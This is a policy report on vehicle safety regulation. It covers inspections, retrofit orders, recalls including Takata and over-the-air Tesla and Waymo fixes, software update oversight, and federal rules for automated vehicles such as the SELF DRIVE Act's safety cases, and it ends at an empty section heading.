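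Several American states have ended safety inspections. New Jersey stopped them for private cars in 2010, and Texas did the same in January 2025 but kept them for commercial vehicles. New Hampshire passed a law in 2025 to end its inspections, and the company that ran the testing system challenged the law in court.

The best studies have found that inspections have little or no effect on crashes. Peter Christensen and Rune Elvik reported in 2007 that inspections in Norway reduced technical defects but not crashes. Alex Hoagland and Trevor Woolley compared New Jersey with similar states and found in 2018 that ending inspections had not significantly increased deaths or crashes caused by mechanical failure. Inspections do find faults. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found in 2015 that 12 to 18 percent of cars in Pennsylvania failed their inspection. But many drivers would presumably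 have repaired those faults anyway, or driven for a long time without crashing because of them.

A real benefit could also be too small for these studies to detect. In a national survey, NHTSA identified the vehicle as the critical reason for about 2 percent of crashes. If the same were true of deaths, and inspections prevented a third of those, they would have prevented about 240 of the 36,640 deaths on American roads in 2025. A $20 annual inspection of each of the country's 290 million vehicles would cost $5.8 billion a year, or about $24 million per life saved. Inspections would have to prevent several times as many deaths to match the cost per life saved of most equipment rules for new cars.

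However, inspections would also give a government somewhere to check a device that it required private owners to add, as the EU needed to do with truck mirrors. A state that ends inspections loses the easiest place to do this, although it could still demand proof when owners renew their registration.

### Charging old cars to enter a city

A low-emission zone restricts where people drive an old car but lets them keep it. In London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, which has covered nearly the whole city since August 2023, drivers pay £12.50 a day to use a car that fails the emission standard. The charge applies to most gasoline cars from before 2006 and most diesel cars from before late 2015. Cameras read license plates, so nobody needs to stop or inspect the car. An owner can pay, drive elsewhere or replace the car.

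Transport for London says the share of vehicles in the zone that met the standard rose from 91.6 percent in June 2023 to 96.7 percent in September 2024. It also says the mayor's air-quality policies have had a "substantial impact" on the number of old vehicles in traffic (Huseyin, 2025, *High compliance within ULEZ leading to big cuts in NO2 emissions*). Some of the increase would have happened anyway as owners replaced old cars.

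Germany used similar zones to encourage retrofits. From 2007 it gave owners of diesel cars €330 in tax relief for adding a soot filter, and it raised the annual tax on diesels without one. A car with a filter could also qualify for a better sticker, which let it into more city centers. However, owners had tens of thousands of ineffective filters installed before the authorities noticed.

A city could charge private cars that lack automatic braking in the same way, though none seems to have done so. The city would need a record of which cars have the equipment. Registration records usually show a car's emission class, or enough to work it out easily, but they often don't show which safety options the first buyer chose.

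### Devices for convicted drivers

Courts and licensing authorities can also require drunk-driving offenders to install an alcohol interlock, a breath tester that keeps the engine from starting if the driver has been drinking. Every American state has some kind of interlock law, and most require the device even after a first conviction. The offender usually pays for it, typically $70 to $100 a month.

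A 2011 review by Randy Elder and colleagues found that interlocks typically reduced repeat arrests for drunk driving by about two-thirds while they were installed, but the effect disappeared once offenders had them removed. A 2016 study by Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe found 15 percent fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes in states that required interlocks for all offenders than in states that did not. The main weakness is that many offenders never install one. Some say they have no car, and some drive without a license or borrow another car.

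Lawmakers have begun to apply the same idea to speeding. The District of Columbia passed a law in 2024 on speed limiters for dangerous drivers, and Virginia and Washington State followed in 2025. Virginia's law, which took effect in July 2026, lets judges order a limiter for some reckless drivers instead of suspending their licenses. Washington's law, which starts in 2029, requires drivers to have a limiter to drive again after certain suspensions. These laws are too new to show whether limiters reduce crashes among offenders.

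The usual objections to retrofits are weak here because the driver has already endangered other people and would often lose the right to drive otherwise. A limiter may also work better than a suspension, since many suspended drivers keep driving.

### What makes a retrofit order work

The truck rules suggest that retrofits succeed when the device is cheap and bolts on, the owner is a business, and officials can check for the device at an inspection or before issuing a permit. The table shows whether these conditions held for the truck rules and three other cases.

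| Rule | Cost per vehicle | Who had to act | Where officials could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trailer tape | About $280 | Businesses | Truck inspections | Fewer crashes in the dark |
| EU truck mirrors | €100–150 | Businesses | Annual test | Effect unclear |
| London truck permit | Several hundred pounds or more | Businesses | Permit | High compliance, fewer casualties |
| US truck speed limiters | Low for many trucks | Businesses | Truck inspections | Withdrawn |
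| British front seat belts, 1960s | Low | Private owners | Police checks | Little use until 1983 |
| French breath testers, 2012 | €1–2 | All drivers | Police checks | Abandoned |
| California diesel trucks | Often over $10,000 | Businesses | Registration | Much less soot |

Governments can make private owners add equipment, as Britain did in the late 1960s when it ordered owners of cars first registered from 1965 onward to fit front seat belts. Those cars already had mounting points for belts, so the job was simple. But only about 40 percent of people in front seats wore their belts until 1983, when the law required it and the share rose above 90 percent.

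A requirement to add equipment can fail even when the equipment is cheap. In 2012 France required every driver to carry a disposable breath tester. The government postponed the €11 fine for not having one, then suspended it indefinitely, and repealed the requirement in 2020. Without a penalty, drivers had little reason to buy a tester, and a tester left in the glove compartment did nothing to stop a drunk driver.

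California's diesel rule is the strongest evidence that a government can require expensive retrofits. In 2008 the state ordered owners of heavy diesel trucks to add soot filters or buy newer trucks, and by 2023 nearly all had to have engines from 2010 or later. The state delayed some deadlines after the recession and gave out large grants. From 2020 it refused to register trucks that didn't comply. A related rule covered trucks serving ports. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that under this rule the share of trucks with filters at the Port of Oakland rose from 2 to 99 percent between 2009 and 2013, and average soot emissions fell by about three-quarters. Many owners complied by replacing the truck, so the rule was partly an order to scrap old vehicles.

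Effective enforcement therefore seems to matter more than price or the type of owner. But the speed-limiter plan met all three conditions and still failed, because the truckers it would have slowed opposed it and the government doubted the benefits. Installing a device also doesn't guarantee better safety. From December 2017, most American long-distance truckers needed an electronic device that records their driving hours. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in 2021 that drivers broke the limits on hours less often, but crashes did not fall, and drivers for small companies sped more, perhaps to make up the lost time.

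### Fairness to owners of old cars

A retrofit that costs the same for every car burdens poorer owners most. A $300 device adds 0.6 percent to the price of a $50,000 new car, but it equals 10 percent of the value of a $3,000 old one. The owner of the old car is probably poorer and may need it to get to work. Owners who can't pay could lose their jobs if the state takes their cars off the road.

The usual reply is that other people bear the risk. If a company saves money by not adding a mirror to its truck, a cyclist the driver can't see is put at risk and gets none of the savings. The people in danger may also be poor, since pedestrian deaths in the United States are more common in low-income neighborhoods.

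The risk to others justifies requiring a device, but it doesn't settle who should pay for it. If the public gets most of the benefit, it can reasonably pay part of the cost, as it did in Germany and California. London also offered residents up to £2,000 to scrap a car that failed the city's emission standard. Such payments can make a rule fairer without weakening it, but if a grant is less than the price of a replacement, even the poorest owners must pay the difference.

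Retrofit orders for trucks seem fairer partly because businesses can pass on some of the cost to customers. But many trucking businesses are one person with one truck. The London Assembly noted in *Assembly wants a safety permit grace period for smaller road haulage companies* (2024) that most British trucking firms are small companies with narrow margins, and that a record number had failed the year before. It wanted to give small firms more time if they had been unable to register their trucks, but not to exempt them from the equipment requirement.

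Exempting the oldest vehicles is the simplest way to protect poor owners, but it can leave out the vehicles that most need the equipment. The EU's order to add mirrors to existing trucks did not apply to those registered before 2000. The Netherlands and Denmark had already adopted national rules that covered some of these older trucks, so the cutoff date was based on cost rather than a technical limit.

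## Can a maker be made to change cars it has already sold?

A recall makes the manufacturer repair vehicles it has already sold, at its own expense, whereas a retrofit order puts the burden on the owner. American law requires a recall when a vehicle fails to meet a safety standard that applied to it, or when it has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Recalls reach far more vehicles than retrofit orders do. According to the Congressional Research Service, makers recalled 87.5 million vehicles and parts in 2015, up from 16.3 million in 2013.

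### From complaint to repair

NHTSA usually finds violations of a standard by testing new cars, but it can also ask for the maker's evidence. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and the agency opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators will examine the data behind Tesla's certification and its decisions that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

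A defect is harder to prove because there may be no set test that the car has failed. In 1975 a federal appeals court set out the usual approach in a case about broken wheels on General Motors pickups. It held that a part is defective if it fails in a significant number of vehicles in normal operation, including misuse by owners that the maker could reasonably have foreseen.

Investigators start from owners' complaints, crash reports, makers' data or a petition, which anyone can file. In September 2026, a petitioner sent NHTSA links to three videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency began evaluating the petition on October 9. If the evidence looks serious, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to an engineering analysis, typically the last stage before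 a recall. In March 2026, it upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, to an engineering analysis and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

Most makers announce a recall before NHTSA orders one. Once a maker decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell the agency and normally 60 days to write to owners. It must then repair the vehicle free of charge, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. The maker may charge for the remedy if the first owner bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the notice.

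The law does almost nothing to make owners get recalled cars repaired. A dealer may not deliver a new car with an unrepaired defect, and a large rental company may not rent one out, but a private owner can ignore the recall letter and a used-car dealer can sell the car unrepaired. In Germany, the authorities can take a car off the road if its owner ignores a serious recall. They did this to some Volkswagen diesels, rigged to cheat emissions tests, whose owners refused the software update.

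### Which standard a recalled car must meet

A recall doesn't bring an old car up to a new standard. Electronic stability control was compulsory by 2013, so a maker has to fix a 2013 model whose system fails the test. It doesn't have to add stability control to a 2005 model sold without it, even though that car is more likely to skid.

A car can meet every standard and still have a defect, so regulators can sometimes use a defect investigation to seek more than the standards required. In 2013 NHTSA asked Chrysler to recall 2.7 million older Jeeps because their fuel tanks, which sat behind the rear axle, could leak and catch fire in a rear-end crash. Chrysler replied that the Jeeps had met the fuel-system standard of their time, but it eventually agreed to fit trailer hitches to about 1.6 million of them as a buffer. Even in this case, NHTSA compared the Jeeps with other vehicles of the same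 period rather than holding them to the tougher rear-impact test it had since introduced.

### Takata's airbag inflators

The largest recall in American history involved airbag inflators made by Takata, a Japanese supplier. An inflator is a metal canister of solid propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which is cheap but sensitive to moisture, and most of the recalled inflators contained nothing to keep it dry. Over years of hot days and cooler nights, the propellant deteriorated until it burned too fast. The pressure could then burst the canister and drive pieces of metal through the bag, even in a crash that would otherwise have caused only bruises.

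Honda first recalled about 4,000 cars over Takata's airbag inflators in November 2008. Recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators in the United States and roughly 100 million worldwide. Exploding inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured at least 400. Takata, which had manipulated test data, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 and went bankrupt, so carmakers paid for most of the repairs.

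Suppliers could not make replacement inflators fast enough, so NHTSA gave priority to the oldest cars and those in hot, humid states. Some owners first received a new inflator of the same type, which was safe for several years but then had to be replaced too.

Even the most dangerous cars stayed on the road for years. In some Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003, up to half of the airbag inflators burst in NHTSA's laboratory tests. Honda had recalled those cars between 2008 and 2011, but in June 2016 about 313,000 of them, almost 30 percent, were still unrepaired. Honda sent letters, telephoned owners and knocked on doors. By February 2023 only about 8,200 unrepaired cars remained, partly because owners had scrapped many of the others. In 2025 Stellantis told the owners of another 225,000 older vehicles to stop driving them until a dealer had replaced the inflator.

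Completion rates are low for ordinary recalls too. The Congressional Research Service cites a study by J.D. Power, a market research company, of recalls between 2013 and 2015. Owners had 67 percent of vehicles repaired in recalls of fewer than 10,000, but 49 percent in recalls of more than a million, for which spare parts are harder to supply and makers can't telephone everyone. The completion rate was 73 percent for vehicles from model years 2013 to 2017 and 44 percent for those from 2003 to 2007. An old car has often changed hands several times, so the maker may not know who owns it, and an owner who uses a neighborhood mechanic has little contact with dealers. Recalls therefore work worst for old cars, which new-vehicle standards also don't cover. In Takata's case, old cars were also the ones whose airbags were most likely to explode.

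### Recalls without a garage

A maker that can update a car's software over the air doesn't need the owner to visit a dealer. The best-known example is Tesla's December 2023 recall of 2,031,220 vehicles with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* describes at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. The agency concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

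Tesla had installed the new software on 90 percent of the vehicles by the end of March 2024. The table compares this with four other Tesla recalls, using figures from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) and the corresponding reports for 24V554, 25V092, 24V967 and 25V170.

| Tesla recall | Remedy | Vehicles | Share remedied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | Software | 2,031,220 | 98.8% by end of 2025 |
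| Failure to detect an open hood | Software | 1,849,638 | 99.3% by mid-2026 |
| Loss of power steering | Software | 376,241 | 99.9% by March 2026 |
| Airbag that may tear | Physical repair | 487 | 75% by mid-2026 |
| Exterior panel that may fall off | Physical repair | 46,096 | 46% by March 2026 |

All five recalls involve the same company and fairly new cars, so the difference probably comes from the method of repair. (The loose-panel recall is also the newest, and its share was still rising.)

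Software speeds up only the last stage of a recall. NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021, more than two years before the recall. The power-steering case took almost as long. According to Quartz (2026), NHTSA began its evaluation in July 2023, Tesla issued the recall in early 2025, and the agency closed the case in June 2026.

### Did the Autopilot fix work?

A completion rate shows how many cars received the software, but not whether it made them safer. NHTSA began reviewing the Autopilot remedy in April 2024, four months after the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons, including crashes in updated cars and the agency's preliminary tests.

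Tesla's remedy had five parts, including larger warnings on some models, closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the agency's doubts about the remedy. Updated cars had been in 20 crashes, and in nine of them the car hit something or someone ahead. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference between the old and updated software in when warnings began. Another part was meant to make it clearer to drivers that they had switched off the automatic steering, but owners had to turn this option on and could turn it off again while driving.

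Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, since about 1.8 million cars already had it and nobody expected it to prevent every crash. Measuring its effect requires comparing crashes per mile on Autopilot with and without the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage needed to do that. The camera test and the optional setting are stronger evidence, and they suggest that parts of the remedy changed little for many drivers. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

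The agency also asked why Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same crashes, such as one to reduce skids on wet roads, without including them in the recall. It had asked a similar question in 2021, when Tesla updated Autopilot to recognize the flashing lights of emergency vehicles during an investigation into crashes with them. Teslarati, a website for Tesla enthusiasts, quotes the agency's reminder that a maker must start a recall when it determines that its vehicles have a safety defect. In the site's view, Tesla was improving its cars, not correcting a defect.

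An over-the-air update can fix a car without the owner taking it anywhere, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" anachronistic for such updates. But a formal recall requires the maker to describe the fault and report how many cars it has fixed, and it lets NHTSA review the remedy. If a maker quietly corrects a dangerous fault instead, outsiders can't check whether the correction worked.

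### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, can change cars already on the road even more easily than Tesla can, because it owns all its vehicles. According to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026), the company had issued six recalls by June 2026, three of them since December 2025.

The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had earlier programmed its cars not to obstruct buses. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction that should move.

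Waymo detected the first known case on September 22, decided on a fix on October 30, and installed it on the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall on December 10, after the repairs were complete. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The problem continued even though the repair reached every vehicle in 12 days. The NTSB, the federal board that studies transport accidents, is examining incidents with school buses in Austin from January 2026. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After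 the* (2026) reports. NHTSA wants to find out, among other things, whether the later incidents have a different cause from the one Waymo corrected.

In the spring of 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. It had no permanent fix yet, so it kept the cars away from places and weather where floods were likely. According to NHTSA (2026), every vehicle had this temporary remedy by April 20, four days before Waymo's safety board decided on a recall.

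The third recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six such cases in Phoenix in April, after which Waymo limited freeway driving until it made some changes. On May 18, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, released new software between June 16 and 29, and began returning to freeways on June 25.

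These two cases show that a company has more control over cars it operates than over cars it has sold. Waymo could keep its whole fleet off freeways while engineers looked for the cause of the problem, whereas the maker of a privately owned car with a dangerous fault can only ask the owner to stop driving it.

Waymo's reports on the school-bus and construction-zone recalls cite no breach of a federal standard, because no standard covers how a car must behave near a school bus or a closed lane. NHTSA is planning tests of such skills, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Until then, it relies on its power over defects to police how automated cars drive. That power covers cars already in service, but the agency generally uses it only after something has gone wrong.

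### How much an update can change

Software can change even a car's basic mechanical performance. In May 2018 Consumer Reports found that a Tesla Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, more than a large pickup needed. Tesla sent out new brake software remotely, which no earlier maker could have done, and within about a week the same car stopped in 133 feet.

This weakens one of the main reasons for leaving existing cars alone. NHTSA expected most new cars to need only better software to meet Standard No. 127 on automatic emergency braking. Some cars already on the road presumably have good enough sensors too, so their makers could send them the better software at little cost per car. An order to send it would resemble the truck retrofits that worked, since businesses would do the work and officials could check the completion reports. But federal standards don't require these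 updates, because they stop applying to a car at its first retail sale.

Such an order would still be hard to carry out. A maker would have to test the new software on every combination of camera, computer and brakes it had sold, and software that brakes too readily could cause crashes in all those cars at once. Many older cars can't receive brake updates over the air, and they will stay on the road for a long time.

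A software update also can't add missing hardware. Tesla's Autopilot remedy suspends a driver's use of the system after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a working cabin camera, because a car without one is less able to detect whether the driver is paying attention. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would have to replace the computers in some older cars whose owners had paid for Full Self-Driving, because the existing ones weren't powerful enough. Those cars have to go to a service center for the upgrade, as they would for an airbag replacement.

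The greatest new danger is that an update can put a fault into a whole fleet overnight, whereas defective metal parts usually fail in one car at a time, often after years. In October 2021 Tesla withdrew a test version of Full Self-Driving within about a day because it could make cars brake for no reason, and then recalled 11,704 vehicles. Tesla could remove the fault quickly over the same connection that had spread it. Waymo's school-bus fault was harder to notice because the cars otherwise drove normally, and it lasted about two months. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA.

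### Who checks the next version?

American makers don't need permission to send out a software update. They may not knowingly disable equipment that a standard required, and they must recall cars if an update creates a safety defect. But NHTSA normally learns of a problem after the update has gone out. The system works like self-certification for new cars, except that the car can change every few weeks.

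Under type approval, an authority approves a particular design, so the system fits badly with software that changes. The United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe, Japan and many other countries addressed this problem in 2020 with Regulation No. 156. The European Union applied it to new types from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024. A maker must have a system for managing updates, which an authority audits and approves with a certificate valid for up to three years. The maker must also record which software each car has, protect updates from tampering, tell the owner what an update does, and make sure a failed installation leaves the car in a safe state.

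The regulation mainly requires the maker to check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it could, as a change to the braking or steering could, the maker must go back to the authority before sending it out. The maker can release a new music player without asking. Identification numbers for the approved software let an inspector check whether a car has a version the authority knows about. This controls the process well, but the maker judges first which updates matter, and a small change to how a car predicts traffic might not look like a change to the approved design.

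China has gone further. A notice issued by two government agencies in February 2025 requires makers to file updates with the authorities before sending them out and to get approval for any update that adds automated driving. It also forbids them to use updates to conceal defects. That April, a few weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, officials told carmakers to send updates less often and to stop testing unfinished driver-assistance features on customers. A compulsory national standard similar to the UN regulation has applied to new types of car since January 2026. Regulators still use updates for recalls, as in September 2025, when Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 cars to correct their highway driver assistance by software.

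U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, would as introduced in February require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to issue the rule. The maker would have to describe the sensors, computers and backup systems, state where and when the system can drive, and set out its hazard analysis and its criteria for acceptable performance. It would also have to explain how the system responds to emergency vehicles and school buses and obeys local traffic law.

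Under this rule, Waymo would have needed to argue that its August 2025 release still waited for school buses. Writing that argument might have prompted engineers to test the new predictions around school buses. Waymo might also have repeated the conclusion of its previous safety case, because the instructions about school buses had not changed. The bill requires the maker to write a safety case and give it to NHTSA on request, but it doesn't require NHTSA to approve the safety case before the maker releases the software.

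Much would depend on what counts as a version, which the bill's list of definitions leaves out. If every release counts, makers may copy most of the previous document and change a few lines. If only major releases count, a small change with large effects could be released without a new document.

Requiring approval in advance would catch more faults but delay repairs. Waymo took 18 days to finish installing its school-bus fix after deciding on it, and a three-month review would have left the faulty software on the road for most of the winter. A regulator could let makers send out urgent corrections immediately and review them later, while requiring approval for updates that add new abilities or new places to drive. Makers would then have a reason to label ordinary updates as urgent corrections. The regulator would also need enough software engineers to tell the difference, which would be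 difficult for NHTSA with its shrinking staff.

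## How are automated vehicles being admitted to the road?

Governments decide which automated vehicles may use public roads, and often where, at what speed and in what numbers, but no country requires cars to drive themselves. In February 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for vehicle safety, said of autonomous vehicles, "No one is or should be mandating AVs," according to the trucking magazine Land Line.

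In the United States, federal law covers the vehicle and state law covers its use. A robotaxi based on an ordinary car needs no federal permission. Waymo, for example, added its sensors and computers to the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV, and kept the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, so the car still met the federal standards. Those standards don't include a test of how well a car drives itself.

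Some states fill part of that gap. California requires separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer the vehicles to the public. A separate commission licenses paid rides. In October 2023 the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a crash in which another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Texas required little beyond insurance, registration and obedience to traffic law until 2025, when it passed a law requiring companies to get state authorization.

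### Standards written for human drivers

Federal law becomes an obstacle when a manufacturer leaves out the driver's controls. Besides the brake pedal, the standards require mirrors and cover the wipers, the defroster and the display showing which gear the car is in. A driverless car has little use for most of these, but its manufacturer can't certify it without them. The crash-protection standards posed a similar problem because they were written for cars with a driver's seat, but NHTSA revised them in March 2022. A passenger sitting where the driver would normally sit must now get the same protection as a front passenger, and vehicles that never carry people are exempt from the occupant-protection requirements.

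The agency is now working through the other standards. In September 2025 it announced plans to revise the rules on gear displays, wipers, defrosters and lamps. The June 2026 proposal on the brake standard would drop the pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that in July the head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider no longer requiring steering wheels in driverless cars.

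Standard No. 135 requires a brake pedal and sets stopping distances. NHTSA can drop the pedal requirement and let a computer do the braking while keeping the stopping distances, which matter just as much in a robotaxi. However, removing the controls causes problems in emergencies. If a converted Jaguar stalls in front of a fire station, a firefighter can get in and drive it out of the way, which is impossible with a vehicle that has no steering wheel.

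NHTSA has so far tried to settle such problems by persuasion. In the summer of 2026 it sent developers a letter asking them to bring solutions to meetings that it would schedule by the end of July. It warned that it would use its enforcement powers against any that failed to act. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, points out that NHTSA named no company and set no performance standard in the letter. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would go further by requiring companies to follow standard procedures for working with emergency services.

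### Exemptions for 2,500 vehicles

Until the standards change, a maker can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Makers of automated vehicles usually argue either that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, or that the exemption will help them try out a new safety feature at least as good as the one the standard requires. An exemption on either ground covers no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months and lasts up to two years, after which the maker can apply to renew it.

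The delivery company Nuro received the first exemption for an automated vehicle in February 2020. Its R2 was a small van with a top speed of 25 miles per hour and no room for people, so it didn't need mirrors or a standard windshield. NHTSA allowed up to 5,000 over two years, but Nuro built far fewer. General Motors applied in February 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, a Cruise shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA still hadn't decided when the company shelved the vehicle in July 2024.

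Other exceptions cover vehicles that a company doesn't sell. Since 2015, established carmakers have been able to test noncompliant vehicles on public roads. NHTSA can also exempt vehicles for research and demonstrations, and in August 2025 it did so for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicle has no manual controls. Tesla instead certified its Cybercab as compliant, and NHTSA is auditing that claim.

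The 2,500 limit is an odd safeguard against bad automated driving, because it applies to vehicles that lack required equipment, regardless of how good their software is. A company could put 25,000 converted cars on the road without an exemption, while a rival with better software but no brake pedals could add only 2,500 a year.

### A federal driving test

A standard for the driving itself would address the risk more directly. On September 3, 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles. The department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists four aims, which are safety, regulatory certainty, innovation and travel across state lines. Under safety, the department promises the first federal standards for the competence of automated vehicles. Claims Journal reported that officials had already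 begun work on such requirements by July, in response to mishaps on the road.

NHTSA would have to make these tests objective and repeatable, as the 1966 Act requires. Some skills can be tested this way. For example, a tester can park a school bus on a track, switch on its red lights and check that the car stops and stays stopped. But Waymo's school-bus fault occurred when the software mistook a waiting car for an obstruction, so a track test would have caught it only if the test had included a waiting car.

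Makers could also design vehicles around the published test scenarios, much as they once designed airbags around a single dummy. NHTSA could make that harder by publishing a range of positions, speeds and lighting conditions and choosing from it on the day of the test. Each combination would still be a repeatable test, but the agency would need far more tests to cover ordinary driving than it needs to test a brake.

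### The SELF DRIVE Act

Lawmakers have tried to write a federal framework for automated vehicles since 2017, when the House unanimously passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. That bill never became law. The 2026 version relies mainly on the safety case. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, describes the resulting standard as very different from its predecessors.

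Legislation before the U.S. Congress would bar makers from selling an automated driving system without a safety case, a document supporting the conclusion that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of crashes, death or injury. The safety case would have to show that the system recognizes the limits of the conditions it was built for, responds properly to pedestrians and cyclists, and can bring the car to a safe stop. It would also have to describe the maker's defenses against hackers.

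The bill would let NHTSA set "objective content requirements" for safety cases. An official can check objectively whether a safety case contains a hazard analysis, but must use judgment to decide whether the analysis is convincing. The bill therefore meets the 1966 Act's objectivity requirement only by regulating what the document contains. A maker could satisfy the content rules with a poor argument, although NHTSA could still order a recall if the vehicles proved dangerous.

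The bill would also bar any standard from requiring manual controls meant only for a human driver in a vehicle designed to drive itself on every normal trip. But a passenger would have to be able to tell the vehicle to stop safely, and then get out. Companies newer than the established carmakers could also test noncompliant vehicles, and NHTSA could let them carry paying passengers in limited numbers.

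Since 2021, NHTSA has required crash reports under an emergency-style order that it can revise or withdraw. The order currently requires the most serious crashes of automated vehicles to be reported within five days. The bill would replace it with a permanent national database but give makers more time to report, up to 30 days after the crash or 10 days after learning of it, whichever is later. The database would cover crashes that involve a death, a trip to the hospital, an inflated airbag, a towed vehicle or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

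For five years after the rule, makers would also have to report their systems' mileage every quarter so NHTSA could calculate crash rates. The database would record only crashes. After Waymo cars blocked traffic during a blackout in San Francisco, Representative Lori Trahan also wanted data on unexpected stops, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

The limits on state law have been the most contentious. Once a maker has developed a safety case, no state could ban the sale of the maker's system or vehicle, or require separate crash reports to the state. Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee in January that the draft would also take away state powers over traffic law, insurance, registration and inspections. The bill introduced three weeks later expressly preserves all of those powers, along with common-law liability.

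It is less clear whether California could keep its permits. The ban concerns making vehicles, selling them and introducing them into commerce, while a robotaxi permit concerns operating them. Smart Cities Dive reports that Adam Raviv of Sidley thought the draft might leave room for state rules on vehicles in use. A company that lost its permit would presumably argue that barring a vehicle from operating also prevents its sale.

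### Who reads the safety case?

Brooks (2026) had a more basic objection to the bill. Makers would have to hand over a safety case only if NHTSA asked for it, and the public would have no right to see it. He compared the safety case to a quiz that companies "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". The version introduced in February did not change these terms.

Industry groups replied in general terms. In *Written Testimony of Hilary Cain*, Cain (2026) argued for the Alliance for Automotive Innovation that a federal law would strengthen oversight by replacing differing state and local rules with national standards. She also said the crash database would help NHTSA write performance standards for automated vehicles. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) made a similar case to the Senate for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo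 and Zoox. He argued that without a federal framework, the states would lead regulation and American companies would be at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Neither argument gives a reason for a company not to send NHTSA a document it has to write anyway.

NHTSA can check a maker's certification by buying the car and crashing it, but it has no independent test for a safety case. It therefore needs the safety case more than it needs an ordinary test report, and there is a stronger reason for makers to submit it. This weakens the best defense of the bill, which is that makers already certify their own cars without routinely sending NHTSA their crash-test results.

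Makers could submit safety cases to NHTSA without needing its approval. Filing each one on the day the system was released wouldn't delay the release, and after a crash investigators would know what the company had believed beforehand. NHTSA has a small staff and would probably read only some of the filings closely. Lawyers might also make the documents less frank if they expected outsiders to see them, so the agency would need to keep some technical details confidential. These are reasons to design the filing requirement carefully, but they don't justify leaving NHTSA to ask for documents it may not know exist.

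House members have been stricter about trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a separate bill that would order a safety standard for automated trucks and buses within two years. Makers would have to show, through a safety case, that each vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A person would have to be on board if the vehicle carried placarded hazardous materials or if its passengers were mainly children. Anyone driving or supervising an automated truck or bus remotely would need the proper license and have to be in the United States.

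### The cap of 90,000 and the state of the bills

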